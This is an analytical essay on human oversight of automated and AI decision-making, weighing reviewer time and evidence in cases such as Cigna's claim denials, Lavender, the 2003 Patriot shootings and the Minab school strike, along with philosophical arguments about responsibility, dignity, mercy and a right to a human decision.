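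Simulations don't put lives at risk, so their results need to be compared with real accidents. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a white lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the man in the driver's seat. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), uses the crash to show how such systems fail outside the conditions they were designed for. The crash also shows that a human overseer can miss a danger even when his own life depends on noticing it. Investigators found that the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least ten seconds.

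Soldiers have made the same kind of mistake in combat. Horowitz and Kahn mention two incidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries' software had misidentified the aircraft, and the crews belonged to an organisation used to relying on the automatic settings. Both these crews and the crew of the *Vincennes*, who made the opposite error, knew that lives depended on their decisions.

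Accidents like these show that people can be inattentive even when the stakes are high. They can't show how often high stakes help, because nobody investigates the crashes that an alert driver avoided. The experiments in which researchers varied the size of a cash prize are better evidence on that point. Larger prizes made people slower but not much more accurate.

Fear of blame can also push an overseer to agree with the system, as it may have done with the bail judges. The EDPS paper points out that operators may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to be right. A doctor's mistake is more visible and personal when they dismiss a correct warning than when they repeat the software's mistake by accepting a wrong one.

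Expertise in the task offers more protection than fear does. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still answered most of those cases incorrectly. Taib's readers were also experts, and they were badly misled when the software marked nothing. An expert who forms her own opinion first can compare it with the system's answer. If the software has marked nothing, she has no answer to compare and may not realise that there was anything to judge.

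Confidence makes people less willing to change their answers, and the effect is similar whether or not the confidence is justified. In Holbrook's first experiment, people who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. People whose first answer was right were also somewhat less likely to change it, so their confidence had some basis. But a doctor who is sure enough of her diagnosis to ignore a bad suggestion from ChatGPT will ignore a good one just as easily, unless she tends to be surer when she is right.

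## What a reviewer can check in the time allowed

Even an expert with good reason to trust her own judgement needs time to examine a case and information beyond the system's answer. Many organisations give reviewers too little of either. A person still officially makes the decision, but what that person adds depends on how many cases arrive and what the screen shows about each one.

### The staffing arithmetic

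Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets for attack, and a person must approve each one. Reviewing them all takes just under 6 person-hours at 20 seconds per target, and 500 person-hours at 30 minutes per target.

| Time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed to finish in one 8-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |

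Sixty-three analysts are not many for a large military. At $100 an hour, the thorough review would cost $50,000, and a single Tomahawk cruise missile costs around $2 million, so cost is a poor reason to spend only 20 seconds on each target. But trained analysts may be scarcer than money, and some targets will move before the half hour is up. And if new software proposes ten times as many targets and the staff stays the same, analysts will have three minutes per target instead of thirty.

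Extra time helps only if the material in front of the reviewer can reveal the mistake. In a simple model, a share q of the system's errors leaves a trace in that material, and a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find a trace when there is one. If her chance of finding a trace she has not yet found stays the same from minute to minute, the share of errors she has caught after t minutes is q × (1 − e^(−t/5)).

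| Errors that leave a trace | Caught in 20 seconds | Caught in 30 minutes | Caught in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 6% | 90% | 90% |

A reviewer with 20 seconds catches very few errors, even with good evidence. With poor evidence, she catches at most a fifth of them however long she looks, so a second half hour of review adds nothing. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers also get bored, but too little time and poor evidence are both problems in real cases, and they need different remedies.

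### Denials at Cigna

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, a large American health insurer. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused some 60,000 claims in one month.

Software called PxDx compared the code for each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it, and sent the mismatches to a doctor to refuse. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 of them took about ten seconds. Doctors approved the refusals in batches, so the figure of 1.2 seconds per claim is an average, not the time anyone spent reading a particular claim. According to the report, the doctors didn't open the patients' files at all.

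Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it covered routine, low-cost procedures, and that it sped up payment. Cigna also said that the review came after treatment and so denied nobody care. This reply addresses how much harm the refusals did, but doesn't explain what the doctors' signatures added. The real decision seems to have been made earlier, when somebody drew up the list of accepted diagnoses.

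The missing evidence was in the patients' files, which might have explained why a doctor had ordered an unusual test. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 full-time doctors for the two months. Cigna could also have paid the claims that nobody had time to read. An insurer that refuses unread claims chooses to risk denying valid ones rather than paying invalid ones.

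### Lavender

The most disputed figure of this kind comes from the war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the army used a system called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. One officer reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male. According to a summary by Longreads (2024), the army didn't require officers to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the system had marked someone.

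The officers checked that the target was a man because the armed groups have few if any women in their ranks, so a female target meant that the system had made a mistake. Abraham's sources said that Lavender also sometimes marked police officers and rescue workers whose communications resembled those of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. A man wrongly marked for any of these reasons would have passed the check, however long an officer spent on it.

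Abraham's sources said a manual check of several hundred cases found an error rate of about 10%. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The rate measures only how often a marked person was not a militant, so it leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in the same attack.

The Israeli army denies the central claim. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the army confirmed using AI to guide its officers but said that the output is advisory and that humans make the key decisions.

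The two accounts are partly compatible because the officers describe what they did, while the army mostly describes its rules. An army can require an independent examination and its officers can still spend 20 seconds on it. A log of when each officer opened and approved each target would largely resolve the disagreement, but no outsider has published one.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries had very little time to decide whether to fire, and almost all their evidence came from one system. On 23 March, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming towards them. The crew's equipment sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer,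 probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The crew fired and killed both airmen.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight path. Its criteria were broad enough to fit such missiles from around the world, although Iraq could have had only a few types. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. The army had also trained them to react fast and trust the system.

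The inquiry thought that the crew would probably have spared the Tornado if they had waited, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Waiting would have helped only by bringing in new radar data, since the crew would have learned nothing from looking longer at the same symbol. But a crew who believe a missile is about to hit them have a strong reason not to wait.

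Ten days later another battery shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former soldier and Pentagon official, describes the incident in his 2018 book *Army of None*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that no missile could leave until a person acted. When a false track appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. Nobody ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The new safeguard required a person to act but did not ensure that the person knew what the action would do.

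The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main month of fighting, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If every flight had passed a battery, software that mistook one in 4,500 for a missile would have produced about as many false missiles as there were real ones. A crew who knew this would have wanted other evidence before firing, but the symbol on the screen looked the same whatever the odds.

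### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died, and other counts are lower. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the region as head of Central Command, told the Senate that an American bomb may have been the cause. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that he knew of no other incident with civilian casualties in more than 13,600 strikes. He could count only the mistakes that somebody had discovered and reported to him.

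Most other information about the cause comes from anonymous officials. Two of them told The Washington Post (2026) that the military's initial investigation pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error on the target list. CNN's sources said Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard base.

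In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports former officials' description of the usual procedure. The base would have been on a list that the military had built over decades and its lawyers could scrutinise, and reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer with no older picture to compare with the recent one would have had little reason to doubt a file that called the place a base. Looking for longer wouldn't have changed that, but an internet search might well have, because information about the school was public.

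Members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target's accuracy, according to Military Times. An official could truthfully answer yes if someone had checked the coordinates against the database that contained the mistake.

Other reports suggest that the military had the right information, or at least a warning. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst had noted that the site was a school, but others missed the note, and that computer systems did not exchange data. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.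 The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the software staff used to develop targets.

If these sources are right, Minab involved both faults. The reviewers' evidence was stale, and commanders didn't take the time to replace it even though the software had flagged the problem. The hurry was also partly avoidable, because the target had been on a list for years and someone could have spent the half hour checking it long before the war.

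### What Maven contributed

The role of AI in the strike is disputed. The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and lets staff plan strikes in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take. It can also suggest and rank targets. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

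The New York Times (2026) reports that investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs had caused the mistake. It also reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the lists. The Pentagon says that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on every strike.

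Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this error. That is plausible for software that compares old and new pictures and searches the web, but software that only reads the outdated database would make the same error faster. Even if Maven played no part in misidentifying the school, it may have contributed by making a thousand targets a day possible, which left less time for each one. This last point is a guess, because nobody has published how long anyone spent on this target.

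Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a September 2026 Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and the military has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

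Adding public information is sensible because it doesn't come from the Defense Intelligence Agency's files, so it can contradict them. But Maven cannot correct the official databases, and a mistake that stays in them can mislead anyone who uses them without Maven. More warnings may not help much if commanders have already bypassed earlier ones to save time.

The people choosing targets have also had little chance to learn from the case. Cohen's sources said in July that Central Command had restricted access to the investigators' interviews, even for commanders who were still launching strikes and might have used them to avoid mistakes, and had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that its findings, submitted in April, needed more work because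 the failures went back years. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed another Bloomberg report, which said the Pentagon would not publish the investigation until after 3 November at the earliest.

### The report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, American officials discovered a mistake before anyone was hurt. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the spring and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

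According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. By the time officials called off the operation, military aircraft were in the air and, according to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel were preparing to board.

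The operation stopped because officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and saw that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. It isn't known who looked or why, and *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) treats the discovery as unexplained. It matters whether a routine check caught the error or someone happened to be curious, because the military can't rely on someone being curious.

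The account comes entirely from four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command had no immediate comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have responded to a boarding.

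Officers who receive an intelligence report can't repeat all the work behind it, so they treat its familiar format as a sign that an analyst has weighed the sources. A chatbot can produce that format even if nobody has weighed them. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher at Stanford and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

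Ten officers could each have spent an hour reading this report without learning anything more about the cargo, because they would all have been reading the same mistake. The officials who found the mistake went back to the intelligence the chatbot had used. Similarly, after the false alarms of 1980, American bomber controllers usually had to check the direct sensor feed. CNN found that the military has no single standard for verifying AI output, and that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures.

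## Responsibility, mercy and being judged by a person

Many people would object to software choosing targets and prison sentences even if it did so more accurately than any human reviewer, however much time the reviewer had. Some would want the decision made by a person who feels its weight, and some by a person whom a court could punish. Others would want only an explanation of the decision, which may not have to come from a person.

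### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too expensive. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial here. He argues roughly as follows:

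1. An army may fight only by means that leave someone who can fairly answer for the deaths.
2. Programmers and commanders can't fairly answer for choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The machine can't answer for them either, because nobody can punish it.
4. So armies should not use such machines.

The first premise is about respect. An army that kills without anyone answering for it would, in Sparrow's words, "treat our enemy like vermin". He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. To support the second premise, he compares the programmers of a machine that learns to parents whose children have left home. And if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander who sent it did not choose them.

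The third premise depends on what punishment is. Sparrow thinks it has to make the offender suffer, in a way that would leave us feeling we had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a kind of person, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place. (The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this, and argues that engineers could make robots that respond to blame.)

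Sparrow also compares the machines to child soldiers, who choose whom to shoot but can't fairly be blamed for it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use this comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them. Simpson and Müller think Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings that followed, because it is negligent to give a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it. They accept that perhaps nobody is fully responsible when, as sometimes happens, a child does something terrible that no parent could have foreseen. But a government that arms a machine can foresee that it may kill the wrong people.

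This reply works well for existing weapons. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow himself doubts that the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous, because people had chosen what it should attack and where. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and calls the whole idea incoherent, arguing that if a machine really makes decisions, it is responsible for them, and if it doesn't, the people behind it are.

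A milder gap in responsibility remains. An engineer who builds a bridge to the required standard isn't to blame if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. Simpson and Müller think that regulators could likewise limit how often a weapon may fail, and that some wrongful deaths would then be nobody's fault. They think the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. Fairness is harder to show in war than on a road. Drivers who accept a small risk on a bridge get to cross the river, but a family living beside a target gains nothing from the weapon unless the alternative was a less accurate one.

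Sparrow's argument also weakens as machines improve. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, point out that if a machine never made a mistake, it would hardly matter that nobody could be blamed for one. Armies without robots also often fail to meet the condition in his first premise. Even when a person made the decision and a court could punish them, their government has to be willing to pursue it. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, its captain received a medal for his time in command, and the United States eventually agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

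### Taking responsibility and taking the blame

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that radio intercepts indicated the enemy was close by, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and hurt two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

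Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, because AI "computes; it does not judge". His story is weak evidence for this, since human judgement failed when every source agreed, and he grants that software able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. The story better illustrates what answering for a decision involves. Another officer with the same reports might well have given the same order, so Ramos may not have been at fault. But the wounded men knew whom to ask, and he could tell them what he had believed and why.

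A commander who relied on a machine could also accept the decision as his own. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone senior enough could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Because that person would have volunteered, punishing them would be less unfair than Sparrow feared, and the prospect of punishment might make them careful about what they deployed. But a minister who had accepted responsibility for 10,000 drones couldn't tell a widow why one of them had attacked her husband. Elke Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs), treats this kind of answer as central to responsibility. She traces the word "responsibility" to a Latin term for a pledge given in return, and argues that debates about legal compliance have neglected the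 people to whom an army owes an answer.

In practice the blame often falls on someone much more junior than a minister. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, and they shut off the emergency pumps. The Los Angeles Times soon ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the coverage focused much less on the people who had designed the control room or the managers who had ignored a filter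 that kept clogging.

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe is another of her examples, and the legal outcome supports her argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, then charged Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame for not watching the road, but she hadn't chosen the braking delay or decided that one person per car was enough.

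Anyone who wants a human in the loop so that somebody is responsible should ask what that person controls. If an analyst has 20 seconds to review each target, a court can punish him for a mistake, but the punishment won't help the next analyst spot one. Responsibility can also rest with the people who choose the system, set its limits and decide how many people monitor it, since they usually control more of the outcome than the person who approves each decision.

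In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen sees it as an advantage of autonomous weapons that they would move guilt from young soldiers to companies, commanders and governments. He also thinks that spreading culpability is good in itself, because carrying twice as much of it is more than twice as bad for a person. If the badness grew with the square of each person's share, dividing the culpability for a wrongful strike equally among a panel of 11 would reduce the total badness to an eleventh of what it would be if one commander carried it all (11 × (1/11)² = 1/11).

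But people with a tiny share of the blame may also feel little need to be careful. Riesen concedes this about drone pilots, but replies that diffused responsibility can't change how a machine behaves. It can still make the machine's designers and testers less careful, and the machine will have any faults they leave in it.

### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that something would be wrong with killing by machine even if the machine killed only legitimate targets. They imagined a racist who joins the army because the enemy soldiers belong to an ethnic group he hates. His country's cause is just and he obeys the laws of war, yet something seems wrong with what he does. Their explanation is that a soldier ought to kill for the right reasons, for example because the target threatens innocent people. A machine has no beliefs or desires,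 they say, and so can't act for any reason.

Skerker and colleagues, two of whom made the original argument, admit that the argument "cuts both ways". A machine that can't act for good reasons can't act out of hatred or revenge either. If enough soldiers kill for bad reasons, replacing them with machines would be an improvement by the argument's own standard. Riesen replies instead that the reasons can belong to the people who wrote the machine's rules. A bank clerk can carry out the wishes in a dead woman's will without knowing why she left her money to her niece.

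A family under bombardment has far more reason to care about whether the bomb hits their house than about what the attacker was thinking. If conscientious soldiers would kill 20 civilians in an operation and machines would kill 10, insisting on soldiers means ten more civilians die. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say that their objection always counts against the machine, but that a sufficiently better record could outweigh it. They don't say how much better the record must be, which leaves a general or a legislator with little guidance.

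They also accept that their objection applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians, because such a mine chooses whom to kill, but not to an ordinary mine that kills whoever steps on it. They agree that the discriminating mine would be better in that it spares civilians. But an objection that applies only to the better mine can't be the main objection to weapons of this kind.

Skerker and colleagues later offered a different foundation. They argue that soldiers give up the right not to be attacked, but only to other beings who can understand what a life is worth. Machines can't understand this, they say, because they have no projects of their own and no sense of their own mortality. The argument therefore requires a person who feels, or at least one who expects to die, as John Haugeland's argument about understanding did. But soldiers never actually make such an agreement, and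 conscripts don't even volunteer to serve (the paper sets their case aside). Some soldiers might also prefer to face a machine that could take the risk of waiting for their surrender. The theory is quite plausible as an explanation of why many people find these weapons grotesque, which is mainly how Skerker and colleagues present it.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, urged governments in 2013 to suspend the development of lethal autonomous robots. He later argued that a machine reduces the people it targets to data and leaves them nobody to appeal to for their lives. In a 2012 article, Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against such weapons, compared killing in war to a trial. He thought that a court that convicts someone without a human considering the case hasn't done justice, even if the verdict is correct,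 and that the same is true of a decision to kill.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) shares the concern. Its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) argues that the loss of human agency, responsibility and dignity is most serious when a weapon targets people directly, rather than tanks or missiles. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes one of its experts as saying that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post published on 3 December, soon after governments failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Owuamanam's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a guest post on the same blog, argues that such weapons will do the most harm to the people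 least able to build or resist them.

Ordinary weapons are no more respectful than autonomous ones, which is an obvious difficulty for the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a map reference never sees the people there, and they can't appeal to him. Sparrow returned to this problem in *Robots and Respect*, where he conceded that the case for autonomous weapons being evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, though he thought it strong enough to support a ban. Jenkins and Purves replied in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) that the supposed difference in respect between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the gunner at least knows he is killing people and could refuse, but the same is true of the officer who launches an autonomous weapon. Their argument is strongest against a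 weapon that roams for weeks and picks out people nobody had in mind at launch.

The argument may be stronger in hospitals and courts, where the person deciding already has a duty to the person concerned. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that judges and doctors owe a particular kind of respect to people they send to prison or refuse treatment. This respect requires someone to appreciate what the decision means for each person's life and accept the decision as their own. Reading out a computer's conclusion isn't enough, even if human experts would have reached the same one. Susienka also worries that officials who pass on a machine's results may stop thinking of the law as something they could change, whereas a judge who has to apply a harsh law in person may begin to question it.

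Susienka weakens the case by adding that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability. Grove and Meehl's example of a prisoner with a revolver shows that the odds matter a great deal to someone who faces them only once. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this claim, but it does require the person deciding to pay real attention, and many human decisions don't get that attention. The Cigna doctors who refused claims without opening the files, for example, didn't bear the moral weight of those decisions in any way a patient would have recognised.

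Suppose a doctor gives a patient her full attention but misses a cancer that the software would have found. The patient is treated with respect but seriously harmed by the missed diagnosis. A doctor could avoid this by using the software, checking its reasoning, and then explaining and defending the decision as her own, which seems to meet Susienka's standard. Susienka doubts that people in that position would often overrule the machine. But the patient can only observe whether the doctor listens and explains, and a doctor can do both without being distressed.

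### Mercy

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and didn't shoot. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, spared a man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because he was "visibly a fellow creature". The laws of war allowed Orwell to fire. The argument from mercy is that any set of rules for killing or punishing people will permit some harm that a decent person would refuse to do in the particular case, and that a machine that only follows the rules will do that harm every time.

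Engineers could program a robot to spare anyone who is half dressed. Perhaps that would be a stricter rule and not mercy, but it would still save the man with the trousers. Human mercy also depends on who is holding the rifle. The writer Robert Graves, another of Walzer's examples, saw a German taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

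Putting a person in the loop doesn't produce mercy if the rules forbid it, as courts have found with mandatory minimum sentences. In 2004 an American judge, Paul Cassell, sentenced Weldon Angelos to 55 years in prison for selling marijuana while possessing a gun. Cassell called the sentence "unjust, cruel, and even irrational", but he had to impose it because Congress had fixed the minimum terms.

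Judges who have discretion don't show mercy evenly. The United States Sentencing Commission reported in 2017 that Black men were 21.2% less likely than similar white men to have a federal judge go below the sentencing guidelines without a request from the prosecution. When judges did go below them, Black men's sentences were still 16.8% longer than those of similar white men. The commission could adjust only for differences in its records, and judges may have known of others. But gaps this large make it hard to defend discretion by citing only the people it helped.

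Mercy and prejudice can be difficult to tell apart, even in an experiment. In a 2016 study, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, but the differences were legally irrelevant. The share who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two groups, while a precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was.

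The first result is a problem for anyone who values human judges because they can explain themselves, since these explanations left out what seems to have mattered most. Software is easier to test for this. Researchers can change a defendant's race in the file, run the case again and see whether the sentence changes, which they can't do with a judge who remembers the first hearing. But a model that applies the same rule to everyone would also have given Angelos 55 years. If legislators want software to allow for mercy, they will have to say in advance who can depart from the rules and on what grounds, which they have often been reluctant to do for judges.

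### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and cites the law professor Aziz Huq as an advocate of such a right. But Huq's 2020 article "A Right to a Human Decision" is largely sceptical. Huq considers four possible grounds for the right: that humans are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that the state should treat each person as an individual, and that machine decisions harm others. He finds that none justifies a general right. Machines are sometimes more accurate. A machine can receive evidence and give reasons, while a human jury usually gives none. Human officials, like machines, sort people into categories. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that meets enforceable standards of due process, privacy and equal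 treatment.

Many people prefer to have a human decide. In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the decisions turned out well. This was partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. People found the machine more acceptable when it only gave advice.

A later pair of experiments suggests that feeling may matter less in court. In 2022 Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked people to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. People thought the human judge fairer, but the gap shrank, and in some comparisons disappeared, when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision they could understand. People preferred human judges more because they expected an accurate and thorough decision than because they expected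 the judge to understand the litigant's point of view. If these findings hold, much of what people want is a hearing, careful consideration and an explanation, and they may come to accept these from a machine as its record improves.

That preference also depends on how people expect other humans to treat them. In a 2021 study of medical decisions, Min Kyung Lee and Katherine Rich found that people who trusted human medical care thought AI was less fair than humans, while people who distrusted human care saw little difference. A right to a human decision is worth less to someone who expects the human to be prejudiced.

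All these studies asked people about imagined cases, mostly before they had used today's language models, and someone who has just lost custody of a child may feel differently. People can also feel fairly treated by a charming judge who is biased. But their preferences still deserve some weight in themselves, and one way to respect them would be to let each person choose between a human and a machine. This could work for patients, who would bear most of the risk of choosing a less accurate doctor. It would work badly for bail, because a defendant who planned to commit another crime would choose whichever judge was easier to fool, and someone else would bear the risk.

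## Rules for oversight and arrangements that have been tested

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since 2018, gives people a limited right to a human decision. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

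Other rules require a clinician's decision, a commander's judgement or human control. Nearly all require a person to take part, but very few require evidence that the person catches mistakes.

### Credit scores and Article 22

The weak point of Article 22 is the word "solely", since a bank might escape the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every result. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after getting a poor report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA only calculated a score, and the lender made the final decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the reasoning, which was that a low score led to refusal "in almost all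 cases" and that any other reading would let companies circumvent the article. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

The ruling's test is who determines the outcome, which is better than a test of who signs. But it doesn't settle how much work the lender's employee has to do. The UK GDPR has a similar gap. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, and courts will have to decide what "meaningful" requires.

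In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a wider reform. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states had dropped this change from their first compromise draft. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that the European Parliament had yet to agree its own. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged.

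### Article 14 of the AI Act

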